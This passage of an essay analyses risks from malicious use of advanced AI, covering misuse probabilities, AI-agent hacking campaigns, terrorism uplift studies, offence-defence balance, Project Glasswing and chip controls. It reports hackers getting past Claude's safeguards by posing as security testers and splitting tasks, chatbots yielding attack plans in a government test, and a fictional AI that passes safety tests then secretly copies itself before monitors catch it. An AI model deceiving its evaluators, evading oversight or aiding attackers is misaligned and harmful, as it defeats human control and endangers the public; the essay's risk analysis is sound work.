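A careless developer usually wants the damage to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, disclosed attacks by their own agents on outsiders in 2026 and strengthened their controls. A malevolent person who controlled an AGI would hide the damage, repeat whatever worked and resist anyone who tried to switch the system off. They might also aim for something worse than death, such as permanent rule by terror.

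David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, add that malevolent people are unusually likely to gain power. They focus on four personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) and cite dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Some studies suggest these traits are more common among business and political leaders than in the general population. A dictator with an AGI might be able to preserve his rule after his death, which past rulers rarely managed. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, tried to make Egypt worship a single god, but his successors restored the old ones.

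These arguments concern the damage each malevolent holder could do, and give little indication of how many there will be. If careless holders were fifty times as numerous, malevolence would account for more of the expected harm than carelessness only if each malevolent holder did over fifty times as much damage. Nobody has a sound estimate of either ratio. Securing weights and restricting access also work against both kinds of holder, so which kind poses the greater risk affects policy less than one might expect. The distinction matters most for insiders and political leaders, because one person might direct an AGI with little supervision, and their character would then be the main safeguard.

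### The chance that at least one actor misuses AGI

Suppose n actors can misuse AGI disastrously, and each does so independently with probability p. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested p = 0.01 and n = 100, which gives a 63 per cent chance. With ten actors, the chance is 10 per cent. Lukas Gloor replied that a p of 0.01 was too low. A p of 0.05 gives 40 per cent for ten actors and over 99 per cent for a hundred.

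The right value of p depends on who the actors are. One per cent looks high for a hundred ordinary companies, but low for a hundred groups that downloaded a model to misuse it. As costs fall, the kind of actor changes as well as the number, so p may change as n grows.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because the same laws, safeguards and political tensions affect many actors at once. Suppose p is the same for every actor and is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, so the average is still 0.01. If p is 0, nobody misuses AGI. If p is 0.02, the chance that at least one of a hundred actors misuses it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The overall chance is half of that, about 43 per cent.

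| Assumption about p | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, independent | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05, independent | 40% | 99% |
| 0 or 0.02 for everyone, equally likely | 9% | 43% |

The fall from 63 to 43 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because the expected number of actors who misuse AGI is one in both cases. When all the actors share the same p, misuse is concentrated in the scenarios where p is high. If p were 0.02, the chance that two or more of the hundred actors would misuse AGI would be about 60 per cent.

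A law or norm that reduced p from 0.02 to 0 for everyone would remove the danger without anyone having to identify the dangerous actors. Keeping half of the hundred actors from obtaining AGI would only reduce the chance from 87 to 64 per cent. This is a good reason to value measures that affect all actors at once, but the argument holds only if all of them respond.

The actors most likely to misuse AGI are probably the least likely to obey a law. Suppose 95 actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it and another five each have a 15 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the 100 misuses it is then 60 per cent. A law that eliminated the risk from the 95 would only reduce this to 56 per cent, whereas keeping AGI from the other five would reduce it to 9 per cent. Laws and norms can do much to restrain states and companies, but shared measures that work without a sect's consent,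 such as screening DNA orders, are more useful against it.

So far p has combined wanting to do harm with succeeding at it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates them by treating the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. If AI doubled all three, the expected harm would rise eightfold. According to the paper, more conflict among smaller powers would probably increase this harm, mainly by raising the success rate, though the effect on biological attacks is very uncertain. The evidence on people's attempts and successes with present AI systems is strongest for hacking.

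### Hackers who already use AI agents

In 2023, somebody told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, which showed only that giving such an instruction takes almost no effort. Since then, people with more ordinary motives have done much more with AI.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. The hackers pretended to be testing a client's defences and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few decisions in each attack. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work. This account comes from the company whose product was misused. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions in detail, but it published too little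 for outsiders to check its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

A year later, hackers could do this without Anthropic's model. ARTEX, a free program published in July 2026, connects a language model to existing security-testing tools. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek's model.

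The attackers' success rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 70 per cent. CrowdStrike confirmed that they were active inside nine organisations. Its higher figure of about 140 compromised targets, reported in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike reconstructed the campaign from traces and recovered transcripts, and it sells protection against such attacks. Nobody can say how the same hackers would have done in those 11 days without AI.

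ARTEX used familiar techniques and gave the hackers speed and breadth more than new skills. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker working by hand used to issue up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could issue more than 1,500. A person chose the targets, gave the agents further instructions when they had to make important decisions, and in one case supplied them with data from an old leak. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), CrowdStrike concludes that one operator can probably attack more targets at once than they could by hand.

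States were not the only users. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google had seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August, and that CrowdStrike attributed attacks on South Korean financial institutions to what was probably one person in China. Those attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could now run complex attacks on several targets. Amazon found thieves who stole the keys to paid AI accounts and used those accounts to look for more keys, so their victims paid for the compute. But Google had seen no hacking without a person in charge.

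None of these hackers is known to have wanted mass death. They were after secrets or money, as the classification of actors predicts. But anyone could get the tools they used, and those tools have reduced a trained team's advantage over one person in hacking.

Because the attackers rely on the same few models, the developers of those models have some influence over all the attackers at once. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of such technology. This will not affect older models that people have already downloaded. Similarly, copies of ARTEX still circulate, although its developer withdrew the original program in October because of its misuse.

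### What terrorists have done with AI

The best evidence of terrorists using AI for attacks comes from interviews conducted in 2025 and early 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics and to learn from failed attacks. One former commander explained that "trial and error can kill you". The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI, but not of how much it helped, because the men were recalling events and nobody measured the results. The interviewer says that no such case has yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

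The same article describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office, with results published in November 2026, in which investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for bombings and other attacks. The models' safeguards failed, but most terrorist plots need much more than a plan, and a viable plan is not in itself evidence of uplift.

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" in its July 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Guns, improvised bombs and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, according to the summary in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Terrorists have little time and money, and testing unfamiliar technology gives security services more chances to find them. The terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke note that easier planning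 particularly helps scattered groups and the individuals who act in their name. AI could therefore make familiar attacks more frequent or deadly without producing a new kind of weapon. Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Hong and colleagues tested uplift in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

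These percentages correspond to four people and five, so the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent range for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate to about a fifth of the other group's to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most novices into competent virologists within weeks. But it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and none of the participants had the training that some terrorists have.

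The setting helped both groups, because the researchers provided a laboratory, materials and a legitimate reason to be there. A terrorist would have to obtain these without attracting attention. But an AGI might watch every step through a camera and correct mistakes as a good supervisor would, much better than the 2025 models could. The trial cannot show how much that would help.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

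In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

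Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained the reasoning in an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A major event is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. He made several forecasts:

- The attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.
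- An open-weight model may match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, since open models usually trail by about six months.
- The risk of a major event will be credible within a year or two, and may be already.

The first forecast would be wrong if investigators traced the attack to a well-protected closed model. Casper thinks closed models can be very secure when developers combine all available safeguards, whereas anyone can find some 15,000 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face that probably won't refuse harmful requests. His reasoning is sound, but the forecast could be hard to refute in practice. After an attack, people will be tempted to conclude that the safeguards were poor simply because they failed. The forecast about Christmas is easier to check. In August, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. The third forecast is almost impossible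 to test because a credible risk could exist for years without an attack.

Casper is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and nobody has yet carried out a major one with AI. He mentions an attack in India connected with people who had consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin. He thinks models that can hack about as well as Mythos 5 may already be enough for large attacks on infrastructure.

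An event could meet the definition while doing far less damage than people fear from malicious AGI. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack would have qualified by the number of injuries, and a cyberattack could qualify without hurting anyone. The predictions also exclude conventional weapons, so a bombing planned with a chatbot would not count, even if it were the first major attack.

Experts have also estimated the chance of much worse outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks would have catastrophic results within five years, even if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards. This figure is a summary of opinion, and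 it covers more than the chance of a million deaths, because the experts could also count $100 billion of financial losses as catastrophic.

### Skill, materials and secrecy

Mass-casualty terrorism has been rare, even though some people have wanted to commit it. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the American government greatly feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but that terrorists produced only crude ones that killed few people. Whether AGI would change this depends on what held them back.

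One explanation is that they lacked skill. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that expertise is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, since even groups without state backing could afford the laboratory, and that an AI could supply that expertise. Its chief example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had trained scientists among its members and assets that US Senate investigators put at over $1 billion in 1995. Its attempts at biological weapons still failed because it did not understand the organisms it was growing, and the nerve gas it released in Tokyo was too impure to kill on the scale it intended.

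The gas was impure because of haste as well as ignorance. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011) and found that the cult had destroyed its earlier stock after a newspaper reported suspicious traces near its compound. It then rushed to make a new batch because it expected a police raid. Better technical advice would have helped the cult, but its fear of discovery also saved lives by making it rush.

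The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) generalises this point, arguing that chemical and biological attacks are so complicated that security services should notice the preparations, and that AI will help them by flagging suspicious purchases. Aum is a reason not to rely on this, because the police did not stop its Tokyo attack even though it had killed people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier.

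Sceptics also emphasise that terrorists prefer simple weapons. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds little evidence that AI has greatly increased terrorists' capabilities and describes many of the predicted threats as hypothetical. That is a fair reading of the record so far, but terrorists made those choices when complicated weapons were expensive and unreliable. If an AGI made such weapons easier to build, some might choose differently, especially a sect that wants to kill everyone, since guns and cars are of little use for that.

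An AGI could also reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs, because much of the work is planning, research and communication, which the AGI could do itself. Suppose each accomplice has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot with twenty accomplices would stay secret 36 per cent of the time, while a plot with three would stay secret 86 per cent of the time. An AGI that replaced most of the accomplices would therefore make the plotters harder to catch as well as more competent.

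Materials are harder to replace. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and *AI and Cheap Weapons* accepts that free expertise would not remove the cost of producing them. Hacking requires only computers and access to a model, so skill has been nearly the whole barrier, and the evidence that AI lowers it is clearest there. Biology lies between the two. An AGI could supply knowledge and replace some accomplices, but somebody would have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work by hand, or find a supplier or robotic laboratory willing to do it. The 2026 trial suggests that most beginners fail at this manual work even when the materials are free, but it cannot rule out that a trained biologist with an AGI would succeed alone.

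## Whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same AI

An attacker with skill, materials and an AGI may still fail against a well-defended target, and the defenders can have an AGI too. The outcome then depends partly on the offence-defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define this balance for land wars as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

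In other fields the ratio is harder to estimate. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published estimates of what a cyberattack costs differ by six orders of magnitude. He therefore asks how AI will shift the balance rather than where it lies now. He collects nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

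### What decides the balance

Attackers benefit from having many possible targets. If a company has 1,000 computers and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting a particular attacker, the chance that all of them resist is only 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But getting into one computer is rarely enough, because the attacker still has to get through every inner layer of defence to reach something valuable.

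The attacker also moves first and chooses the target, the timing and the goal. But defenders built the systems under attack, decide which machines connect to each other, and can monitor their own networks.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a break-in as a race between an intruder and the defenders trying to detect the intrusion. In a simple version, detection happens at a random moment with rate λ, and the attacker takes a random time, averaging τ, to get through each layer of defence. The chance of getting through n layers undetected is then 1/(1 + λτ)ⁿ. If detection takes as long on average as breaking a layer (λτ = 1), an attacker gets through five layers about 3 per cent of the time. Doubling the attacker's speed raises this to 13 per cent, and the defender would need about nine layers to bring it back to 3 per cent. If AI doubles the speed of both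 sides, the attacker's chance of getting through five layers stays at about 3 per cent.

Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how fast data can leave the network. Attackers often choose to move slowly because moving fast sets off alarms.

An attacker who spends little on each attempt and whom nobody can identify can keep trying after failures. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, notes that most cyber operations are covert, and that even after investigators trace one to a group, they may be unable to prove that a government approved it. Many intruders today stay in contact with their software inside the target's network, and defenders can look for that traffic. An AI agent that could complete the attack without instructions would remove much of that traffic, making the attacker harder to catch and deter.

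### When both sides try harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that if attackers and defenders both doubled their efforts, one side would often gain an advantage. In the paper's models of hacking and ground invasion, more investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Their hacking model concerns a piece of software with N flaws, of which the attacker can expect to find A and the defender D. A flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found and repaired it. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the attacker can expect to keep A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If the software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share s of them, this becomes 100 × s × (1 − s).

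At s = 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has repaired one of them, which leaves 9. At s = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has repaired 25 of them, which leaves 25. At s = 0.9, the attacker finds 90 and the defender has repaired 81 of them, which again leaves 9. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use most of those it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, there are few that only the attacker can find.

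The same pattern should appear wherever a fully defended point is safe, the defender has enough resources to defend every point fully, and partial defences leave gaps that an attacker can use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides used similar AI models, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. With s = 0.5, a defender who repaired 80 per cent of the flaws the attacker found would leave 10 usable flaws instead of 25. The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is more favourable to defenders. Withers thinks complex software contains a practically inexhaustible supply of flaws as long as people write it the way they do now. If so, s stays small however good the tools become, and better tools keep helping attackers.

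The count can also make the later stage look safer than it is, because nine usable flaws may be no better than 25 if an attacker needs only one. Each side would have to find more than about 99 per cent of the flaws before the expected number of usable flaws fell below one.

### When repairs are slow

In the model, defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, somebody has to confirm the flaw and write, test and distribute a repair, and then every user has to install it. Let r be the share of the defenders' finds for which users have installed the repair by the time the attacker strikes. The attacker then keeps 100 × s × (1 − r × s) usable flaws.

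| Share of flaws each side finds | Every find repaired in time | Half repaired in time | One in ten repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |

If defenders repair in time at most half of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found everything. (Its slope is 100 × (1 − 2rs), which cannot be negative when r is at most ½.) Better AI for both sides would then help attackers at every stage.

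Announcing a repair is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument for openness, which is that software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publicity spurs programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, gains much less from publishing where its land mines are. Swire's argument is good for software whose owners respond quickly, but weak for software that nobody maintains.

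### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which was something close to a test of these ideas. It gave a small group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At launch, 99 per cent of those flaws still needed attention, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

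Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the search had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. The company wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings in open-source software and confirmed about 91 per cent, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

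Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, where Anthropic keeps a public ledger. The May figures come from Techzine. The later ones come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| 2026 | Findings in open-source software | Repaired |
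|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 |

Figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) imply that Anthropic had reported 5,083 distinct flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired about 4 per cent of them. The 217 repairs are under 0.6 per cent of all 37,966 findings, but it would be unfair to judge the maintainers by that rate, since nobody had told them about most of the findings.

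Even that figure probably understates the work done. Anthropic did not update the ledger between late May and early September, so repairs may take a long time to appear there. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is a neutral source.

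Human attention seems to be the main constraint. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no security flaw. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, because a serious flaw took about two weeks to repair.

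Organisations with their own engineers did much better. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers who used another Anthropic product to scan their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So r is high for a rich company that owns the code and low for a volunteer project that thousands of other programs depend on.

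The head start was short, since the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test in August. The ledger showed 202 repairs by early September, so for open-source software, most of the head start had gone before most of the repairs arrived. More reassuringly, attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, as far as VulnCheck knew. But attackers may not need new flaws while so many old ones remain unrepaired.

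### From a published repair to an attack

Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to work out how to attack users who have not yet installed it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 RAND Corporation study in which turning a newly found flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. It is unclear how much AI has shortened this time, although models have sometimes produced such attacks in government tests.

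Suppose organisations install a patch at times spread evenly over 30 days. If attackers need three weeks to prepare an attack, 30 per cent are still exposed when it is ready, but if attackers need only one day, 97 per cent are. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warning that present patch cycles "were not built for this environment".

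Defenders cannot safely install every fix at once, because fixes can also do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Withers considers such failures a lasting handicap for defenders. A hospital cannot accept an AI that breaks one machine in a thousand, so it needs a far more reliable AI than an attacker, who can tolerate 99 failures in a hundred attempts.

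Fixing software flaws also leaves attackers many other ways in. According to Verizon figures reported by IT Brew, only about one in five of the break-ins Verizon studied in 2025, excluding staff errors and misuse, began with a software flaw. Many others begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee.

### Attacks cheap enough to try on anyone

Small companies have usually been safe from expert hackers because the hackers' time was better spent on other targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this protection attacker scarcity and argues that AI is removing it. If a firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 2 per cent chance of working, the attempt is worth $400 on average. A human team that costs $5,000 would lose money on average, but the attempts in AISI's simulation cost between about $1 and $85.

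Irregular sells security testing and gives no cost measurements of its own, but some independent evidence supports its claim. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that researchers at Princeton raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by over 40 per cent with less than $36 of computing. Such exercises are easier than attacking real networks, but the result shows that an attacker may need to spend very little to improve a model that is already available.

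Defenders get cheaper tools too, and until recently this favoured them. Antivirus software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, so defenders could protect every computer with it. Withers worries that the best AI will be different, because it gives better results the longer it runs, and every hour costs money. If a thorough search of one system costs $1,000, a company with 10,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick 100 and spend $100,000.

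This disadvantage is smaller for software that many people share, since searching a web browser for flaws once protects everyone who installs the fix. It is also temporary for any given level of AI ability, because the price of that level has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Withers. A defender can soon afford to use last year's best model everywhere, though an attacker can use this year's model in a few places.

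Organisations that adopt new defences late are in the most danger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes them as facing attackers who use AI while their own staff still work by hand. Whether AI favours attack or defence in general hardly matters for these organisations, because only their attackers have it.

### The defender's AGI has to obey the law

An AGI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders would depend partly on who may use it and how. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin examine this in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which they wrote with some help from AI. They consider systems that could take over the world, a higher bar than AGI, and ask whether obedient ones could stop disobedient ones.

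The obedient AI would have advantages that an outlaw lacks, because its owner can raise money openly, hire staff, buy compute, speak to the public with some credibility and call on the authorities. But what the AI may do depends on who owns it. A private security company can protect its clients' systems and little else. The police can act once somebody breaks a law, but only on their own territory. An army or intelligence service can reach further, but risks starting a war. Meanwhile, an attacker can hack into data centres for compute, steal from accounts to pay helpers and ignore borders.

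A dangerous AGI is harder to stop when its owner wants to keep it running. An owner will presumably let others shut down an AGI that is acting against the owner's wishes. But if the owner wants it to seize power, or does not believe it is dangerous, others may have no right to intervene until it commits a crime.

Barten and Martin recommend several overlapping layers of defence and use a fictional story to show how these might work. In the story, an AI passes every safety test before its release, then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Network monitors detect unusual traffic, a separate watchdog detects that the AI is using too much compute, and people isolate it in time. Because the story is invented, it explains the design but is not evidence that it would succeed.

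They also identify a way for the layers to fail together, which they call the single domain theorem. As in Tyre's argument about areas of attack, attackers need to win in only one field if winning there is enough to take over. This is nearly true by definition, but it is uncertain which fields qualify. Releasing a sufficiently deadly disease might be enough, but breaking into one company is not. Seth Herd commented that defences of this kind might gain months to years against AGI, but would not hold against a system with truly superhuman abilities to invent and plan.

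In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) stress that the same AI can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Which side it favours depends on what the system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it and what safeguards surround it.

### Hacking with AGI on both sides

A defender with more compute than the attacker could find more flaws. If the defender finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50, the attacker has 5 left to exploit when users repair all 90 immediately. If users repair only half of the 90 in time, the attacker has 27 or 28 left. That is slightly worse than if the defender finds only 50 flaws but users repair them all, which leaves the attacker 25. Past a certain point, extra compute is better used for repairs than for searching.

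AGI could help defenders most here. Glasswing ran short of people to check reports and write repairs, and an AGI could do both. It might also rewrite old programs so that a mathematical proof rules out whole classes of flaws. That would remove the inexhaustible supply of flaws that worries Withers, if defenders had enough of a head start to finish the work.

The balance could shift towards defence for large technology companies and the services they run within a few years of AGI, after a dangerous period in which both sides find flaws faster than anyone repairs them. Small hospitals, local water companies and owners of equipment that cannot be updated are much less likely to benefit in time. Attackers can also target people instead of machines, and nobody knows whether an AI that warns its user about a fraud will be more persuasive than the AI committing it.

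Withers attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to the months of preparation that a sophisticated attack requires. An AGI that did this work in hours would let a government time such attacks to support an invasion. The victim's automated defences might then strike back before diplomats could calm the situation.

### Biological attack and cure

A pathogen spreads by itself, but someone has to make a vaccine, test it and deliver it to each person. Hendrycks and colleagues think biology favours attackers for this reason. The attacker's laboratory work is slow too, but it can all happen before the outbreak, as in Bengio's example.

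Suppose 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days, it would have doubled 20 times and passed 100 million. AI could shorten the search for a vaccine without saving much of that time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took until December. Slowing the disease would help far more. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to ten days, about 100,000 people would have been infected after 100 days. (The real curve would flatten as the disease ran out of people to infect.)

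Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable AI model of proteins may fail to find a remedy for a toxic agent that a weaker model designed. Breaking a biological process can be easier than repairing it. A defender's lead in AI therefore helps less in biology than in software, where finding a flaw usually makes it much easier to fix.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later research, but their conditions suggest where defenders should concentrate. There are too many possible pathogens to prepare a cure for each, so cures will always leave gaps. But pathogens reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water and touch, and a country could in principle block some of these almost everywhere with filters and protective equipment.

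Barten and Martin say that biology currently favours attackers strongly, though they describe their comparison of fields as speculative. One defence they mention is a vaccine that spreads from person to person. It would spread as fast as the disease, but it would also vaccinate people without their consent, and a government might hesitate too long to use it in an outbreak. If both sides had AGI, attackers who had made a suitable pathogen would probably keep their advantage until physical protection was widespread.

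### Invasions, missiles and drones

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasion, as with software flaws, equal increases in both sides' strength help the attacker at first and the defender later. The border has ten points of attack, at most one unit of force fits at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If both sides have one unit, the attacker puts all of it in one place while the defender spreads its own along the border, and 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, none do, because the defender is now strong enough at every point. The Maginot Line failed in 1940 partly because France had not extended it along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been a significant reason it hadn't.

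Missiles are different because interceptors sometimes miss and defenders can't field enough of them to stop every missile. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of hitting it, on average 2 out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100, so adding weapons on both sides increases the destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the American Strategic Defense Initiative, which spent heavily during the Cold War without producing a reliable shield against nuclear missiles. Drones may be an intermediate case between armies and missiles. A defending swarm can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn, so it might eventually cover all the space around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

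An AGI that ran automated factories could multiply all these weapons. In these models, that would eventually make invasion harder and missile attacks worse. The added production would matter mostly to states, because factories are expensive and conspicuous, and a terrorist group with stolen weights would not have them. Armies and missile launches are also much easier to trace than a hacker or a pathogen, so the threat of retaliation still restrains a government that wants to survive, though it would not restrain a malicious AGI if its holder gained control of a state's weapons and did not care about surviving.

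## Whether the building and spread of AGI can be monitored and stopped

Keeping dangerous AGI away from people who would misuse it matters a lot in biology, where attackers would probably keep their advantage even if defenders had an AGI too. Governments and companies can try to do this when a developer trains a model, stores its weights, sells access to it, or decides whether to publish the weights. After that, they can still control the materials and equipment that an attack requires.

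### Chips and rented computers

Compute is the easiest of these to monitor. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would need roughly a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. They would draw more than 100 megawatts of power, and a building that holds that many chips and uses that much power is hard to hide. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls the usual approach to AI governance "Big Compute". This approach assumes that powerful models need huge clusters, so few actors can build them, and that regulators can tell from the size of a training run which models deserve a closer look.

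The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get some through. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China illegally in 2024. The range is wide largely because nobody tracks most chips after their first sale, which is one reason for proposals to make chips report their location.

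Chinese developers are nevertheless short of compute. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by October 2026 was thought to have used 10²⁶ operations in training, and the largest training run used about a fifth of that. But the best Chinese models were only months behind American ones. The controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs much more than the abilities of Chinese models.

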